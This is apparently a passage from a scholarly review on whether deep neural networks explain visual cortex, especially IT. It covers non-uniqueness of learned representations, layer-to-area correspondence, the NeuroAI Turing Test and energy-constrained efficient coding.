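The argument from purpose is that IT responds as it does because animals need to categorise objects. It rests on the finding that a network optimised for categorisation comes to resemble IT, and on the premise that evolution and experience also optimise the brain.

This conclusion holds only if training on categorisation leads to responses like IT's rather than to many alternatives, and if other tasks don't lead to the same responses. If Dong and colleagues are right that the task permits many representations, it can't fully explain why IT has the representation it does, which limits the goal-driven approach.

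Yamins and Nayebi reply that hard tasks permit few solutions. Even if every good solution to categorisation resembles IT, the resemblance would not reveal which task shaped IT, because estimating an object's distance might lead to the same representation. Xie and colleagues found that networks trained to estimate only distance predicted IT nearly as well as those trained on categories. Yamins and Nayebi themselves say it is not obvious how far correlations between models and brains justify a conclusion about shared evolutionary pressures.

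Bowers and colleagues doubt that the visual system is optimised for classification. They favour the view that vision estimates what objects are like, which supports reasoning about them as well as naming them. They add that evolution modifies existing structures under changing pressures. The human spine, for example, is prone to injury because it evolved from one that suited four-legged animals. They also cite a study in which researchers selected simulated robots for behaving differently from other robots, and these ended up walking further than robots selected for walking. A system can therefore be good at something without having been selected for it, although neither example shows that this is true of IT.

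Uniqueness is not needed for the weaker claim that, given a certain architecture and certain images, training on categories is enough to produce much of what neuroscientists measure in IT. If that claim holds, categorisation is a possible explanation for IT's responses. Researchers can estimate how much categorisation adds by changing the task while keeping the architecture and images fixed.

### Sufficient for recognition, but not necessary

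Dong and colleagues point out that a representation resembling inferior temporal cortex (IT) may be sufficient for good recognition without being necessary for it. In a ResNet-18 with ten categories, at least 503 directions in the penultimate layer don't affect the output probabilities. Filling those directions with activity unrelated to IT wouldn't change recognition, but it would leave at most nine directions useful for predicting IT responses by regression.

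Even sufficiency depends on how closely the representation has to resemble IT. If a linear map turns a layer's activations into the complete IT response, a linear readout can extract from that layer any category it could extract from IT. A high but imperfect score does not guarantee this. If differences between categories accounted for 10 per cent of the variance in IT, a layer could explain the other 90 per cent and contain no information about categories.

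### Matching layers to areas

Early layers often predict V1 best, middle layers V4, and late layers IT. Many researchers infer that the network and the brain carry out corresponding steps in the same order. Yamins and Nayebi argue that this ordering is hard to dismiss, because a layer that predicted neurons only because it had many varied features should not match one area in particular.

The inference holds only if both the intermediate steps and the final representation are unique. Two networks could reach the same last layer through different intermediate steps, and very deep residual networks can have very different intermediate steps at nearly the same training loss. Storrs and colleagues found that networks with 8 to 201 layers predicted human IT equally well, so the number of layers evidently does not have to match the number of brain areas.

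Some evidence also counts against the ordering itself. Bowers and colleagues cite a study by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who used a new set of images and a more powerful brain-scanning design. Only early layers and early visual areas matched well for familiar objects, and no layer closely matched any area for unfamiliar ones.

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, used a stricter test. They replaced a layer's activity with activity derived from a brain region, then checked whether the rest of the network could still recognise the object, as it should if the layer and the region correspond. In three datasets, every region along the ventral stream (the pathway from V1 to IT) corresponded best to later layers. Early visual areas therefore seem to carry information about object categories. The timing of the responses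 suggests that this information reaches them from later areas through feedback, which is absent in networks whose signals travel only forwards.

Better categorisation does not seem to strengthen the correspondence. Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, measured how well the order of layers matched the order of human visual areas in 29 trained networks. Networks with a better match tended to recognise images less accurately. Experiments with altered networks suggested that architecture affects the match, particularly a single forward path whose units combine information from broad regions of the image.

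The conclusion that simple processing stages can support rapid categorisation survives non-uniqueness, because one working network is enough to establish it, however many others exist. Before deep networks succeeded, some neuroscientists thought that explaining responses in the later visual areas might require more complicated units, feedback or precise spike timing. Cao and Yamins argue that these are largely unnecessary for explaining rapid categorisation, since a cascade of simple steps works without them. But a working network doesn't show that the brain takes the same steps.

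Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, recommend that modellers specify which properties of a network they attribute to the brain. A modeller might attribute the network's sequence of stages to the visual system, but not its forward-only connections or its learning rule. Colaço and colleagues read Sexton and Love's result as evidence against attributing the responses of successive layers to successive areas. That result does not refute every other claim based on the same network.

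### Variation between brains as the standard

If no two brains are identical, it seems unreasonable to require a model to match any one of them exactly. Feather and colleagues propose a standard they call the NeuroAI Turing Test: a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. A complete model has to meet this standard for both behaviour and neural activity.

Let $X_i$ be the responses recorded from animal $i$, $X_m$ the model's responses to the same stimuli, and $\mathcal{M}$ a chosen measure of distance. The test compares two sets of distances:

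$$\Delta_{\text{organism}}=\{\mathcal{M}(X_i,X_j): i\neq j\},\qquad \Delta_{\text{model}}=\{\mathcal{M}(X_m,X_i)\}.$$

The model passes if a statistical test fails to distinguish the two sets of distances and a summary such as the mean or median does not show that the model's are systematically larger. Researchers choose the measure to suit their question, and each measure defines a different test.

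Current models score better by this standard. Feather and colleagues report that, on common benchmarks, the best models predict IT at about 90 per cent of the level at which one animal predicts another. Cao and Yamins, who had earlier made a similar correction, reported a correlation of about 0.7 between model and IT, compared with 0.8 between animals, and put the corrected share of explained variance at about 87 per cent. The ratio of those rounded correlations is 0.875, which when squared gives only 77 per cent of the variance, so the exact figure is uncertain. Models fall much further short in other areas, including the auditory cortex and the dorsomedial frontal cortex.

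The proposal does not require a unique solution, since several different networks could pass. Feather and colleagues accept this and argue that experiments can only rule models out. They conclude that the familiar IT benchmarks are nearly exhausted and that the field needs harder ones.

With few animals, though, the statistical part of the test is very weak. Bowers and colleagues note that the five IT studies in a leading benchmark used only three monkeys between them. Three animals give three animal-to-animal distances and three model-to-animal distances. Even if all three model-to-animal distances are larger than the other three, a one-sided rank test gives a p-value of 0.05, which is not below the usual threshold. No model can therefore fail this part of the definition, and the result depends only on the comparison of means or medians. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data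 can make the test too lenient. They recommend measuring how agreement between animals changes with more neurons, stimuli and repetitions.

Distances of the same size can also reflect different kinds of difference, a problem that more animals would not solve. Suppose all brains share a common code and each adds an unrelated peculiarity of size 1, so that any two brains are 1.41 apart. Now suppose a model has no peculiarity of its own and shares the common code except for a component of size 1 that represents an object's pose. The model is also 1.41 from every brain, so it would pass, although every animal represents pose and the model does not. A direct test of pose would reveal the difference, which supports Bowers and colleagues' case for controlled experiments.

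### Populations of networks and a definition of sameness

Training many copies of a network, as Mehrer and colleagues recommend, shows which properties depend on the seed. Researchers can also vary the architecture, images and task one at a time to find out which is responsible for a property. Feather and colleagues describe a stricter standard for models meant to explain individual differences, under which the copies should vary in the same way as real animals. Populations of networks are less informative about evolution, which may have reached solutions that gradient-based training never finds.

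Researchers can also decide in advance what will count as the same representation. This stops them from trying several measures and reporting the one that gives the best match. The criterion also determines which kinds of non-uniqueness matter. If it is linear equivalence, two representations that differ only by a stretched axis count as the same, but researchers can't draw conclusions about distances or single neurons.

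*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* bases the criterion on measured differences between individuals. It also requires the mapping to work in both directions, which would reveal features of the network that the brain lacks.

### What an energy cost can determine

Additional constraints can reduce the number of solutions. For example, simple linear networks have fewer solutions if they must also tolerate noisy weights. *Convex Efficient Coding* shows that limits on energy use can sometimes determine the tuning of individual neurons.

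Its basic problem concerns a population of neurons with responses $z_i$ to stimulus $i$. A linear readout $W$ must recover certain target quantities $y_i$ from these responses. Firing rates cannot be negative, and both activity and connections cost energy:

$$\min_{W,\,z}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\ge 0,\quad Wz_i=y_i.$$

As written, the problem is not convex, because averaging two good solutions can produce a bad one. Suppose one neuron carries the first target quantity and another carries the second. Swapping them gives an equally good solution. But in the average of the two solutions, both neurons carry the same mixture, and no readout can separate the quantities.

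The swap does not change the table of dot products between the responses to each pair of stimuli. The paper proves that the problem becomes convex when rewritten in terms of this table, provided there are more neurons than stimuli. Every locally best table is then also globally best. (Convexity alone does not guarantee that there is only one such table, since a bowl can have a flat bottom.)

A given table is still compatible with any rotation of the responses that keeps them all non-negative. Suppose two neurons respond to one stimulus with activities (2, 1) and to another with (1, 2). A rotation can change these responses to (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34). The dot products and the energy cost stay the same, but the second neuron no longer responds to the first stimulus. If the original responses had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), any rotation would have made some activity negative, and the only possible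 change would have been to swap the neurons.

The paper's theorem extends this idea to larger populations. If the neurons' tuning curves are different enough, every optimal population with the same table contains the same neurons, though possibly in a different order. The test for this treats each stimulus as a point whose coordinates are the neurons' activities. The smallest convex region containing all the points must contain an ellipsoid that is centred on the average response and just reaches zero activity for each neuron. A further condition limits where the surfaces of the region and the ellipsoid may touch.

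One application is to grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. They form groups called modules, each with its own spacing. The condition holds for two cells from different modules unless one module's spatial frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. This may explain why the modules use separate neurons instead of mixing their signals.

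The result supports the traditional practice of inferring what neurons do from their tuning, but only for populations at the optimum of the right problem. Checking the condition can be computationally infeasible for large populations. The requirement for more neurons than stimuli is also restrictive for artificial networks. A layer of 512 units, for example, would be far too small for the 5,760 images from the 2014 study.

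For IT, the optimal representation depends heavily on which target quantities the readout has to report. If it only has to report an object's category, the optimal population would respond identically to all cats, as in neural collapse, but IT does not. If the readout also has to report position and pose, the responses to different pictures of cats have to differ. Researchers would need evidence from behaviour, or from the areas that receive signals from IT, to decide which quantities to include. If they chose them to fit the IT recordings, a good match would not explain why IT represents those quantities.
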